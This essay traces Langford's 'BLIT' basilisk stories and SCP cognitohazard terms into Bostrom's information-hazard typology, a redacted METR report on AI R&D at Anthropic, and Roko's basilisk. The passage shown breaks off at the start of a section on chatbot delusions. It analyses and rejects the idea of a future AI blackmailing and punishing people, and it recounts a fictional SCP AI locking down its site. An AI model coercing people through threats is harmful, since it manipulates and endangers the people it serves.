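# Langford's basilisks and cognitohazards as a way of thinking about information hazards

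## Langford's stories and the SCP Foundation: where the terms come from

In science fiction, a basilisk is an image that kills or disables anyone who sees it. The British writer David Langford introduced the idea in his 1988 short story "BLIT" and named it after the mythical reptile whose glance kills. Contributors to the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction website that opened in 2008, use the broader term "cognitohazard" for anything that harms whoever perceives it. Both words are now also used outside fiction in discussions of information hazards, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for risks that arise from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. People also use them when discussing Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help to build it, and inputs that make people or AI systems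 malfunction.

People who borrow the idea of Langford's basilisk tend to use it to make one of three claims: that mind-harming images are one kind of information hazard among many, that an idea can harm whoever understands it, or that every mind has some input that breaks it. All three have some basis in the stories, which is probably one reason people confuse them.

### The Parrot

"BLIT" appeared in the magazine *Interzone* in autumn 1988. Its main character, Robbo, is a terrorist who uses a stencil and spray paint to put a picture nicknamed "the Parrot" on walls in a mostly Asian neighbourhood. Anyone who looks at the Parrot dies, so Robbo wears "shatter-goggles", which break up his view like a kaleidoscope. The police catch him at the door of a gay pub, and four officers die when they look at his stencil.

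At the station, the surviving officers realise they have almost nothing to charge Robbo with. No law covers "brain hacking", and the only evidence of murder is the stencil, which nobody can confirm is lethal without dying. Robbo expects a fine for graffiti. But he has seen the Parrot in pieces many times through the goggles, and in his cell he cannot stop thinking about them. He begs for alcohol to cloud his short-term memory. The police refuse, his brain works out the true pattern, and he dies.

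The first basilisk story already has a victim, Robbo, who never sees the basilisk clearly. He dies because his memory pieces the image together, whereas the policemen die from looking at it.

Langford places extracts from an official document between the scenes. Its classification, "SECRET * BASILISK", is the only place in the story where the word "basilisk" occurs. The extracts explain that BLIT stands for Berryman Logical Image Technique (Langford later wrote "Imaging"), after V. Berryman, an AI researcher at a supercomputer laboratory called Cambridge IV. One extract concerns a popular magazine that encouraged readers to generate a fractal, a shape that shows new detail however far one zooms in, on their home computers. Some parts of the fractal turned out to be basilisks, with catastrophic results. Nobody in the story knows why the images kill, because the researchers keep dying, but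 another extract gives some theories. The images may be programs that the human brain cannot safely run, or they may make the brain poison itself.

### Langford's account of the mechanism

Langford explained where the idea came from in *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, a column on the website of Ansible, the newsletter he edits. He started "from the mathematical end", with Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The book discusses Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and regular enough for a machine to list, leaves some arithmetical statements that it can neither prove nor refute. In *Author Spotlight*, an interview with Andrew Liptak for the magazine *Lightspeed*, Langford said he had been thinking about basilisk images ever since reading Hofstadter's favourite analogy for the theorem, a music recording that no one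 can play because its resonances destroy the record player.

Langford also drew on what he had read about the failings of pattern-recognition software. The human retina delivers a rather poor image, and the optic nerves and brain do an enormous amount of processing to interpret it. He imagined that one particular image could act as a Trojan horse, a program that does its damage once a system has let it in.

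The images in the stories work roughly as follows. When someone sees one, their visual system tries to recognise the pattern, as it does with everything else in view. The attempt produces something the brain cannot represent, which the document in "BLIT" treats as a kind of Gödelian shock, and the brain stops. The attempt at recognition is the most important step because it is involuntary, unlike finishing a book or following an argument, so the image works without the victim's cooperation.

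Langford has only ever presented this as fiction. He wrote that the two ideas "came together in a blaze of implausibility", and that he hopes such images are impossible. Gödel's theorem is about proof in formal systems, and whether it has any bearing on brains is a separate question.

Nor did he claim to have invented deadly information. SF Encyclopedia's *Basilisks*, an entry that Langford himself wrote, traces the theme back through Lovecraft and Ambrose Bierce to the Gorgons. Three forerunners stand closest to "BLIT":

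- In Fred Hoyle's *The Black Cloud* (1957), an intelligent cloud of gas in space offers its knowledge to human scientists, and the sheer load of it kills them.
- In Piers Anthony's *Macroscope* (1969), an interstellar broadcast begins as a visual lesson in symbolic logic and works up to concepts that wipe out any mind clever enough to follow.
- In Christopher Cherniak's "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution" (1978), a riddle somewhere in a mass of data puts people into a coma. Nobody can isolate it, since whoever identifies it succumbs. A character's tentative description is "the Gödel sentence for the human Turing machine", that is, an input which the mind, taken as a computer, cannot safely process.

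Hoyle's and Anthony's victims have to take in what they receive, and in *Macroscope* less intelligent people are safer. Langford dropped that requirement, and his policemen understand the Parrot no better than a passer-by would. "BLIT" is therefore a poor model for dangerous ideas, at least until Robbo gets to his cell, but a fairly good one for the idea that a mind might have faults its owner cannot reason around.

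### A world with basilisks in it

The sequels are mostly about how people live with basilisks. "What Happened at Cambridge IV" (1990) tells how the first one got out, in the form of a suicide note by the laboratory's deputy director, who is infatuated with Berryman and keeps scheming to protect the laboratory's budget. One scheme, a fake act of sabotage, accidentally kills Berryman's colleague Ceri Turner while she is recording her own neural activity. Berryman uses her recordings to work towards an image that reproduces the signature of death. The laboratory cannot afford protective glasses, so when he succeeds, the image kills him at his screen. The deputy director then picks names from a security watchlist, posts them disks containing the image data in the hope of starting a terrorist movement, and looks at the screen himself.

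Langford published the next story, *comp.basilisk FAQ*, in the scientific journal *Nature* in December 1999. Ansible's version, revised in 2006, imitates the lists of frequently asked questions that internet newsgroups used to post for newcomers. In the story's world, many countries impose the death penalty for posting an image file. Websites need a government licence to show pictures, and officials rarely grant one, so the web has gone back to plain text. A mirror made the basilisk of the old myth safe to look at, but reflection does not help against most of Langford's. The exceptions are a few very lopsided images that kill only in one orientation, depending on which side of the viewer's brain is dominant.

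In "Different Kinds of Darkness" (2000), which won a Hugo Award and was reprinted in *Lightspeed*, terrorists have killed millions by showing the Parrot on live television. A group of schoolchildren live with a blackness outside every window that no torch can light up, though adults seem to see perfectly well in it. The children work out that chips in their optic nerves are editing what they see, with their parents' consent, so that they never catch sight of a basilisk on a wall.

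Meanwhile the children have found a weaker basilisk in the school photocopier, an image called the Trembler that causes convulsions, and have formed a secret society around staring at it. Khalid, the founder, can look for twenty seconds, and Jonathan for a little over ten. Then someone pins the Parrot to the school door. The caretaker glances at it and dies. Jonathan also sees it as he crumples the paper, but he wakes up later in the sickroom. Practice on the weaker image has protected him against the stronger one, and a teacher compares this to vaccination.

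Every defence in these stories has a drawback or a gap. Secrecy fails because other laboratories are already working on Berryman's speculations when the authorities suppress his paper, and they soon have basilisks of their own. Two families of basilisks also sit in the Mandelbrot set, a fractal that anyone with a computer can draw. Goggles get Robbo safely through his work in the street but leave him with the fragments that kill him. Filtering keeps people alive, but they have to give up colour pictures, television and going outdoors. It also gives someone else control over what they see, and the school uses the chips to black out corridors where it does not want pupils to go. Exposure training works best, yet the teacher admits that no adult would have dared to try it, with some reason, since a boy called Harry, who turns out to be a borderline epileptic, goes rigid and bites his tongue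 when he first looks at the Trembler.

Other novelists quickly borrowed the idea, and Langford keeps a list of the borrowings. In two of them, the basilisk affects people who never see one. In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), a character who suspects that spies are watching her terminal scares them off by typing a warning that she is about to display the "Langford Mind-Erasing Fractal Basilisk". The heroine of Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) thinks of the "Langford visual hack" as a viral meme in its own right, because people waste resources whenever they act on the slim chance that it might be possible. A story about a deadly image can therefore do harm even if no such image could exist. Charles Stross uses the idea more literally, with "Langford fractals" that crash brains in *Accelerando* (2005) and a "Langford Death Parrot" in *The Fuller Memorandum* (2010).

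### The SCP Foundation's vocabulary

The SCP Foundation began with one horror post on the message board 4chan in 2007 and moved to a wiki the next year. By July 2026 the wiki had files on more than 10,400 objects. In the fiction, the Foundation is a secret organisation that captures paranormal things and hides them from the public. Most entries are written as confidential reports, with a number, a set of Special Containment Procedures (hence SCP), a deadpan description and blacked-out text. The site has no central canon, and its many writers do not always use a word the same way.

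Two SCP Wiki reference pages are meant to keep the terms consistent, the *Glossary of Terms* for readers and writers and the *SCP Tagging Guide* for contributors labelling a file. The glossary defines a cognitohazard as an object that is dangerous to perceive by any of the senses, though merely being told about it is harmless. Langford's basilisks are cognitohazards in this sense, and so are their most elaborate descendants, the fractal images in SCP Wiki's *SCP-9001*. There, two scientists named Ava Berryman and Robert Langford explore a mathematical set full of these images. The mildest sway behaviour or make viewers dizzy, stronger ones cause nausea or seizures, and the worst kill at once by causing a brain aneurysm.

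For the wiki's contributors, an infohazard can affect people who have had no contact with it. It affects those who refer to it, describe it or, in the tagging guide's version, merely know that it exists. SCP-426, a toaster that people can refer to only in the first person, fits the glossary's definition well and shows that the effect need not be severe. The wiki's sense is much narrower than Bostrom's "information hazard", which includes ordinary true information that someone could use to do harm.

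A memetic hazard spreads from mind to mind. A meme is a unit of culture that people pass on by talk or imitation. In the tagging guide, "memetic" applies only when people exposed to the information can pass its effect to others who never encountered the original. SCP Wiki's *SCP-2559* is about a deadly disease with "memetic properties". In the file, investigators dismiss a 1928 outbreak that killed 43 people in Dingle, Ireland, as ordinary, but reconsider when a similar outbreak reaches Siglufjörður, Iceland, five years later.

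The wiki's best-known borrowing from Langford is the Berryman-Langford kill agent, an image that supposedly guards the page for SCP-001 by killing readers without clearance. The SCP Wiki glossary traces the name to the "Berryman Logical Image Technique" in a short story by Langford. The glossary entry lists kill agents under "memetic hazard" but also calls this image a cognitohazard. Under the tagging guide's rule, only "cognitohazard" is correct, because an image that kills on sight does not pass from one mind to another.

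Other uses are just as loose. The glossary lists a type of cognitohazard that works when someone reinterprets a concept, which is not really perception. The tagging guide applies the term to any anomalous effect of observing a thing, dangerous or not. The Berryman of SCP-9001, by contrast, counts war photography, propaganda and pornography as everyday cognitohazards.

SCP-9001 also changes how the images work, replacing the Gödelian explanation with a search. The fictional Langford writes vision as a function, f(x) = y, where x is the image on the retina, f is the brain's processing and y is the response. He then searches for an x that gives the y he wants. Before he joined the project, his colleagues had sampled the set at random, and more than 99.9% of the pictures did nothing. Berryman shows an audience an older cognitohazard, a picture containing cuneiform writing, and assures them that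 imagining it is harmless because imagination is an imperfect simulation and the eye has to take in the whole picture. The Parrot is different, since Robbo would have left with only a fine if imagining it were harmless.

Most of Langford's defences have counterparts on the wiki, either because it borrowed them or because the problem suggests them. Staff have goggles that blur visual cognitohazards as they appear, and drugs that erase memories, which is roughly what Robbo wanted from the alcohol. They can also take an inoculation, though in SCP-9001 it covers only one image, a kill agent used to keep out anyone who isn't immune. AI systems do the filtering. When a lethal slide gets into a presentation and kills five people in the room, an AI monitoring the broadcast blocks the picture before it reaches 621 remote viewers. Years later, another AI checking a new batch of images deletes most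 of them, locks down its site and then repeatedly asks for its own termination.

Contributors know how all this looks to somebody reading the website at home. *MisterFrown's Proposal-J* describes the kill agent as some spirals on an orange background that have never killed anything. In the story, the image at worst mildly bothers people with sensitive eyes, and everyone in the Foundation except the new recruits has been scrolling past it to read the secret files.

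When "cognitohazard" moved to LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, its meaning changed to knowledge that harms the person who has it. SCP contributors already used "infohazard" for something close to that.

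## Bostrom's typology: mind-harming images as one kind of information hazard among many

Outside the SCP wiki, "infohazard" is short for Bostrom's "information hazard", which covers far more than information that hurts the person who learns it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can do harm, either by itself or by enabling someone to do it. Bostrom left out false information because many of the ways it does harm are obvious. For example, people who wrongly believe that a carcinogenic drug is safe will take it. He also left out orders, such as a dictator's command to invade a country, because the act of commanding causes the harm. He did not try to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of information.

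### Two ways of sorting hazards

Bostrom first sorts hazards by how the information reaches people. A data hazard is a risk from specific details, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a risk from a general idea, even without such details. Physicists who hear that fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and learning that somebody else has built one is a valuable hint. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous idea that is already public, which can help an adversary decide which of many ways of doing harm are worth pursuing.

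The other three modes depend less on what anyone states. In a template hazard, people copy bad role models. In a signaling hazard, people's words and actions reveal things about them. One of Bostrom's examples is that serious academics may avoid topics popular with crackpots, probably including killer images, for fear of looking flaky. In an evocation hazard, a vivid presentation can trigger mental processes that the same content in dry prose would not.

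His second list sorts hazards by their effects and has more than two dozen entries in six groups. Information can strengthen an enemy or a rival. It can damage a market, as when sellers of used cars know more about them than buyers do. It can also lead people into error, spoil their enjoyment, disrupt their computers or give the world a more dangerous technology. The person who learns the information is usually the one harmed by error or spoiled enjoyment, but in the cases of rivals, markets and technology, that person often benefits and someone else is harmed.

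### Where a basilisk belongs

Bostrom meant the two lists to work together, and a basilisk lands on evocation hazard in one and neuropsychological hazard in the other.

The disks that the deputy director posts in "What Happened at Cambridge IV" fit Bostrom's category of evocation hazard. The numbers on them are harmless until a screen displays them as a picture, which kills. Bostrom had much milder effects in mind, but in both cases the harm comes from how the information is presented.

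A neuropsychological hazard is a bad effect that information has on our psyches because of the particular structure of human brains, and that would not arise in a more "idealized" cognitive architecture. Bostrom reasons that learning changes the brain's existing concepts and wiring, and that some of these changes may be for the worse. He suggests, for example, that some mental illnesses might come from unwanted cross-talk between parts of the mind that ought to work separately.

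This is also where Bostrom comes closest to Langford. He notes that literature and mythology have a recurring "motif of harmful sensation", in which someone suffers mental or physical harm merely from an experience that should be benign. His mythical examples are Medusa and the evil eye, and his real one is photosensitive epilepsy.

Bostrom names neither Langford nor the SCP Foundation in the text, notes or references, so the paper gives no direct evidence that he took the idea from Langford. The passage is the same in his 2009 draft, *Information hazards*. He puts "motif of harmful sensation" in quotation marks without citing a source. He does mention Medusa, and Langford traces the theme of deadly sights to her and the other Gorgons.

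Whether a basilisk is a neuropsychological hazard depends on why it works, and the explanation varies across the fiction. In SCP-9001, the fictional Langford searches for images that have a chosen effect on one kind of processing, that of the human visual system. These images fit Bostrom's definition well, as do the lopsided basilisks whose effect depends on which side of the viewer's brain is dominant.

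The Gödelian explanation in "BLIT" fits Bostrom's category badly. If the image kills because any sufficiently powerful reasoning system has something it cannot safely process, then a better-designed mind would also have a fatal input, just a different one. Bostrom's category is about the quirks of human brains, so it doesn't support the claim that every mind has such an input.

Bostrom has a separate type for machines, information system hazard, which is the risk that some input or interaction makes a non-human information system behave badly. Computer viruses, worms and Trojan horses count, but hitting a computer with a sledgehammer doesn't, because information has to cause the damage. An adversarial input, which someone has deliberately altered to make a normally reliable system get it wrong, would belong here.

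Bostrom concedes in a footnote that the human brain is also, in a sense, an information system. But he thinks a category covering every risk from intelligence and robots would be too mixed to be illuminating. Langford ignored the boundary between brains and other information systems when he compared his image to a Trojan horse.

### Is a deadly image information?

Bostrom's definition covers true information, but the Parrot, a picture that stops the brain, is neither true nor false because it asserts nothing. The table lists it alongside three more ordinary cases.

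| Case | Is it true? | Must anyone understand it? | Whom does it harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen's genome | Yes | Yes, whoever uses it to make the pathogen | Mostly other people |
| A film spoiler | Yes | Yes, the person who hears it | The person who hears it |
| The Parrot | Neither true nor false | No | Whoever sees it |
| A false rumour | No | Yes, and someone has to believe it | Its subject, or believers who act on it |

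Only the genome and the spoiler satisfy Bostrom's definition as written, but he does not apply it strictly. He includes computer viruses and the seizures that flashing lights can cause, although neither a virus nor a flashing light is a true statement. In his paper, "information" sometimes means a fact and sometimes means any signal that reaches a brain or a computer, even though only a fact can be true. The basilisk fits the typology in the second, looser sense.

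The strict sense can be saved. Bostrom imagines a man, Bob, who will do whatever a certain scripture tells him but doesn't yet know that it tells him to drink sea water. The commandment is presumably false as morality, but it is true that the scripture contains it, and learning that truth would harm Bob. Similarly, it is true in Langford's world that a certain grid of pixels kills whoever sees it, and a list of the pixels' colours would be true as well.

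These truths are a different kind of hazard from the picture. Reading a list of colours wouldn't hurt anybody, but it would let someone like Robbo cut a stencil, which makes it a data hazard like the genome. Other laboratories were already working on some of Berryman's speculations, and these are an idea hazard. Telling people which corner of the Mandelbrot set to look in would be an attention hazard, since the set itself is public. Much of what goes wrong in the stories is therefore ordinary information hazard in Bostrom's strict sense, and only the final step, when somebody looks at the picture, is strange.

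The four cases also need different remedies. More information can correct a false rumour, and a spoiler warning is enough for people who don't want to know the ending. The genome is hard to keep from the few people who would use it to do harm. A warning label on the Parrot would help only if people could read it without seeing the picture.

### The argument over the word

In *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology*, a LessWrong post of 2 February 2020, Ray distinguished two uses of "infohazard". Some people used it in Bostrom's broader sense, which includes biological research that could help someone make a weapon. Others meant only information that harms the person who knows it, such as a catchy tune or the fact that Amazon will deliver a five-pound bag of Swedish Fish gummies whenever one likes. Ray proposed leaving the term to Bostrom and the people who used it professionally,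 and finding another word for knowledge that harms the knower.

Ray first chose the term "memetic hazard". A commenter objected that the phrase should mean harm from ideas that spread and mutate, whether or not the ideas are true and no matter who is harmed. Ray accepted the objection and quickly switched to "cognitohazard".

Another commenter, who had worked on information hazards for some time, defended the term "memetic hazard". The commenter argued that people already used it for knowledge that harms the knower, and that giving it a new meaning would cause confusion like that between the Council of Europe, the European Council and the Council of the European Union. For academic work, the commenter was happy with researcher Anders Sandberg's phrase "direct information hazard", but admitted that "memetic hazard" sounded cooler and scarier.

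Ray believed that the SCP Foundation used "cognitohazard" in the same way, but the wiki's definition is about perceiving an object, not knowing about it. Ray's main example from fiction, Langford's basilisk, is similarly awkward because the policemen in "BLIT" die without learning anything.

A later post, *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info*, argues for the opposite arrangement. Its example is a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials. Knowing the method would not hurt the average person, who could even sell it, but society would rather that nobody knew. The post reserves "infohazard" for things that people would ask not to hear, such as the end of a book they are reading, and settles on "exfohazard" for the bomb recipe. It argues that "infohazard" has picked up mystical connotations from its use for knowledge that harms the knower, and that these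 could spread to ordinary dangerous secrets. In the comments, someone who had proposed "cognitohazard" a few years earlier said that the word had not caught on, but that people in biodefence still used "infohazard" in Bostrom's sense.

Ray's arrangement seems better because it leaves a published term to the people who use it in their work. But the later post has a better test for the narrower category, which is whether people would rather not be exposed to something. That test covers both the spoiler and the Parrot, and it avoids any argument about whether a picture can be true. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, puts everything under one heading. Its two examples of an information hazard are a formula for easy cold fusion in a garage and an idea that causes people great mental harm.

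### Secrecy

The difference between the spoiler and the bomb recipe matters most when someone proposes withholding information. People are usually grateful to a friend who doesn't reveal an ending. Those who withhold a bomb recipe are protecting the public from some of the people who want to read it, and everyone else has to trust them that the secret is worth keeping.

Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because ignorance has its own dangers and the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. When action is needed, censorship is only one option. People can also put less effort into discovering or spreading certain kinds of information, insure against the harm, or choose a safer format.

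Sometimes the remedy for an information hazard is to release more information, or to change the system that makes the information dangerous. Suppose people buying health insurance can learn their risks from genetic tests, but insurers are not allowed to know the results. The people at highest risk buy more cover, premiums rise, people at low risk drop out, and in the extreme case the market collapses. Universal public health care would solve this problem without hiding any information.

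Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire. An adversary who discovers such an attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable and put more work into it. His example from publishing is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which he considers rather dull but which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The deletion of Roko's post from LessWrong in 2010 is another case of suppression backfiring.

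Information hazards also raise the question of who decides what to restrict. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued in a 1992 essay, "The Weapon of Openness", that people inside a culture of secrecy get their status and power from access to secrets, and so they see publication as a threat to national security. Kantrowitz thought that a country that adopted openness on its own, at least in peacetime, would end up militarily stronger. Bostrom adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

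The case for withholding is that a policy of openness could work well nearly every time and still fail once, catastrophically. The genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 flu are already public, DNA synthesis machines keep getting better and easier to obtain, and nobody can take back a published genome. Bostrom does not choose between openness and withholding, but he observes that perhaps the strongest reason for allowing no exceptions to openness is itself an information hazard, because exceptions could damage the fragile norms of seeking and telling the truth.

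Kantrowitz's complaint is strongest when outsiders cannot check what insiders tell them. Langford's police are the extreme case, because they cannot safely test the stencil. Most real secrets, unlike the Parrot, are safe to look at, so their holders can compromise by showing them to a few people they trust.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, access to internal data and kept the right to redact anything that was not public. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other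 AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

This information does not harm its readers. METR's staff read it in a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and were still able to disagree with the company. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

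In Bostrom's terms, the redactions could be guarding against two hazards. If rivals catch up, Anthropic loses a commercial advantage, which is an intellectual property hazard. If the whole field speeds up, everybody faces the risks of more powerful AI sooner, which is a development hazard. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redaction serves the company and how much serves the public, and Kantrowitz would have expected insiders to confuse the two. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version.

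In Britain, the House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the full version on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and described this as a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne (2026) recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said this was no reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

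## The view that an idea can harm whoever understands it: Roko's basilisk and chatbot-fed delusions

Roko's basilisk is an argument that supposedly endangers whoever reads and understands it, which would make it a "cognitohazard" in LessWrong's sense. Members of Parliament, by contrast, could read Anthropic's redacted evidence without coming to any harm.

### The post and the ban

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", about people who give money to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known about these risks but given less than all their disposable income, and that it would be even more likely to punish anyone who had thought about the punishment beforehand. He added that one person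 at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had had terrible nightmares about this. His solution was to buy a lottery ticket and commit the winnings to AI research, because if every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, the ticket wins in one of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, replied with a furious comment, partly in capital letters. He deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours, according to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong. *Don't Read This Post* (2016), by the anthropologist Beth Singler, quotes his deletion notice, in which he wrote that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He considered this reason enough to remove it even if the argument was wrong. LessWrong banned the topic until October 2015.

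Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, points out that Roko was arguing against MIRI's plan at the time, which was to build an AI that would carry out what humanity would want on reflection. Roko thought the threat of punishment was a reason to change the plan. When a commenter objected that such threats would send a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. Many later accounts mistakenly describe the post as an attempt to frighten people into donating.

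Yudkowsky later explained the ban on Reddit, in comments reproduced in LessWrong's wiki entry, *Roko's basilisk*. He was shocked that someone could believe he had found an idea that would get people tortured and then promptly publish it. He thought Roko's version was obviously wrong but feared that some variant might work, and he saw no reason to leave the post up because he thought reading about the idea could do nobody any good.

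Yudkowsky's comment in 2010 sounded more alarmed. He warned that thinking about a blackmailing superintelligence in sufficient detail is the only thing that gives it a motive to carry out its threat, though he doubted that anyone foolish enough to do this knew enough detail. Outsiders therefore had some reason to think he took the danger seriously, but much less reason to conclude that LessWrong's users believed Roko, because most who commented had rejected the argument.

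The deleted threads consisted largely of counterarguments, so the ban also left people who were already worried with little to read that might have helped. Some of them emailed RationalWiki's editors, who added a section of reassurance to their article.

### Langford or the myth?

Sources differ on where the name came from. LessWrong's entry starts with the legendary reptile and later credits Langford with the modern sense of the word. Singler's 2016 post traces the name to the idea's effect on those who "saw" it, which would fit either origin. Her later paper, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), however, lists Langford's "BLIT" among its references.

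The name "Roko's basilisk" very probably reached LessWrong through Langford, with the myth as a more distant source. The best evidence is in RationalWiki's account. A user called jimrandomh compared the idea to Langford's image in a comment on the original post. For some months people called it "the Forbidden Post", and "Roko's basilisk" first appeared in early 2011, in a comment by a user called cousin_it. Yudkowsky also had Langford in mind when he defended the ban, though he remembered the villains as something like internet trolls who paint a mind-erasing picture on walls for fun. Some early commenters wrote of people turning to stone, as Medusa's victims do.

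### How the argument works

Roko's argument has four steps:

1. The AI wants what humanity would want. About 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved many of them, so it counts every day of delay as a loss.
2. People would have built it sooner if they had expected punishment for holding back.
3. The AI therefore commits itself to punishing those who held back, and people in its past foresee this.
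4. The AI can work out who knew. It gains nothing by threatening people who never heard of it, so only those who know are exposed.

The AI might be built long after its targets have died, in which case it would punish simulations of them. This would threaten only people who regard such a simulation as themselves.

The third step relies on "acausal" influence, in which one party's choice depends on a prediction of what another will do, although no signal passes between them. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one add 6288 and 1048 can be fairly sure what the other would show for the same sum.

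Whether the threat is worth making depends on whom the AI threatens. Suppose the AI gains 10 units of value if one person complies and loses 1 by punishing someone.

| | The AI threatens | The AI does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| A person who would yield | +10 | 0 |
| A person who never yields | −1 | 0 |

The AI never has to punish people who yield, so it loses something only when it punishes those who refuse. An AI that can tell the two groups apart will threaten only the people who would yield. If it cannot tell them apart, and a share *p* of people would yield, its average gain per person from the threat is 10*p* − (1 − *p*). This is positive once *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%, and then someone who refuses might suffer because too many others give in. But the argument depends on an AI that predicts people well, and a firm refusal is a complete defence against such an AI.

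Yudkowsky's angry comment also advised accepting acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignoring all acausal blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents who follow their theory resist extortion. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers a related case, "retro blackmail", in which a wealthy AI system faces a researcher who has had access to its original source code. The system would like to commit in advance to refusing every such demand, and the paper looks for a decision theory that would justify this. LessWrong's entry concedes that nobody has yet formally defined a state of affairs free of blackmail, but adds that nobody has shown that the theories Roko relied on would give in to blackmail, either.

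### Two objections

Once the AI exists, punishing people gains it nothing, because no punishment can make it have existed sooner. The best reply to this objection comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone playing it against a psychological twin who reasons in exactly the same way. Twins who realise that they are bound to choose alike will cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, whereas they would betray each other and get $1,000 each if they assumed that neither's choice could affect the other's. By similar reasoning, an AI might carry out a pointless punishment because being the kind of AI that does so is what made people comply.

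The reply works only if people can predict the AI as well as the twins predict each other. One calculator's answer predicts another's only when both are doing the same sum, and no human can follow a superintelligence's reasoning closely enough to tell whether it would punish anyone or was bluffing. The AI would prefer to bluff, because it would then gain the 10 without losing the 1. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, had the knowledge to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. A frightened reader is guessing about the AI, and the guess will be the same whatever the AI eventually decides. So the objection seems to me to hold for people, though perhaps not for two AIs that can read each other's code.

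A rival AI could also make the opposite demand and punish people for helping to build Roko's AI. Critics make the same point about Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. They object that a different god might punish those who believe for that reason. In practice, people have feared punishment for trying to help as well as for failing to. In 2025 *The New York Times* quoted a blog post by Ziz LaSota, who is associated with a group known as the Zizians and had come to expect endless torture by unfriendly AIs for continuing to try to save the world.

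The best reply is that the rival AIs are not equally likely. Many people want to build an AI that shares human values, and hardly anyone wants one that punishes people for helping, so the two threats might not cancel out. But an AI that shares human values is the least likely to torture anybody. Yudkowsky put the chance of a friendly AI torturing people at about zero, and said he would build a different design if he expected it of a particular one. According to RationalWiki, Roko himself said in 2020 that the argument fails for the same reason Pascal's wager does.

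### Evidence of distress

The argument is unsound, but it has frightened people. The early evidence of this is mostly second-hand: Roko's report of one person's nightmares, Yudkowsky's mention of "some readers", and the emails to RationalWiki. *The Observer* later repeated a rumour that a reader had had a nervous breakdown, which seems to be a garbled version of Roko's report. Roko's own regret is better documented, since he wrote a few months after the deletion that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

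The only sizeable data on anxiety about the basilisk come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former readers. RationalWiki reports that 142 of the 1,606 respondents (8.8%) had felt some anxiety about it. Another 189 (11.8%) had too, but only because they worried about everything. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages may not hold for the whole community, let alone for anyone else.

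In the same survey, 804 people gave a length for the longest time they had spent worrying. Of these, 711 chose an hour or less, and 13 chose a month or more. More people reported time spent worrying than reported anxiety, so some probably counted time spent merely thinking about the problem. Respondents with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were considerably more likely to have felt anxious.

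Fewer people believed the argument than worried about it, so some evidently felt anxious about an argument they rejected. Seventy-five people (5.1%) called it correct, and eight of those had said they did not know what it was.

Part of the trouble may be that checking the argument feels dangerous. To find out whether the threat is real, a reader has to think about it in more detail, which is what Yudkowsky had said creates the danger. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a post that examines the counterarguments, advises anxious readers to pause, because continuing "despite anxiety risks instantiating its object". RationalWiki suggests seeing a therapist who has dealt with scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of having done wrong that often takes a religious form. This fits Singler's 2018 paper, which describes how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments.

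### Delusions that grow in conversation

Long conversations with chatbots are a better-documented case of harm through belief. A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality, which can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking. The press often uses "AI psychosis" for delusions that develop or deepen while someone is talking to a chatbot, but the term is not a recognised diagnosis.

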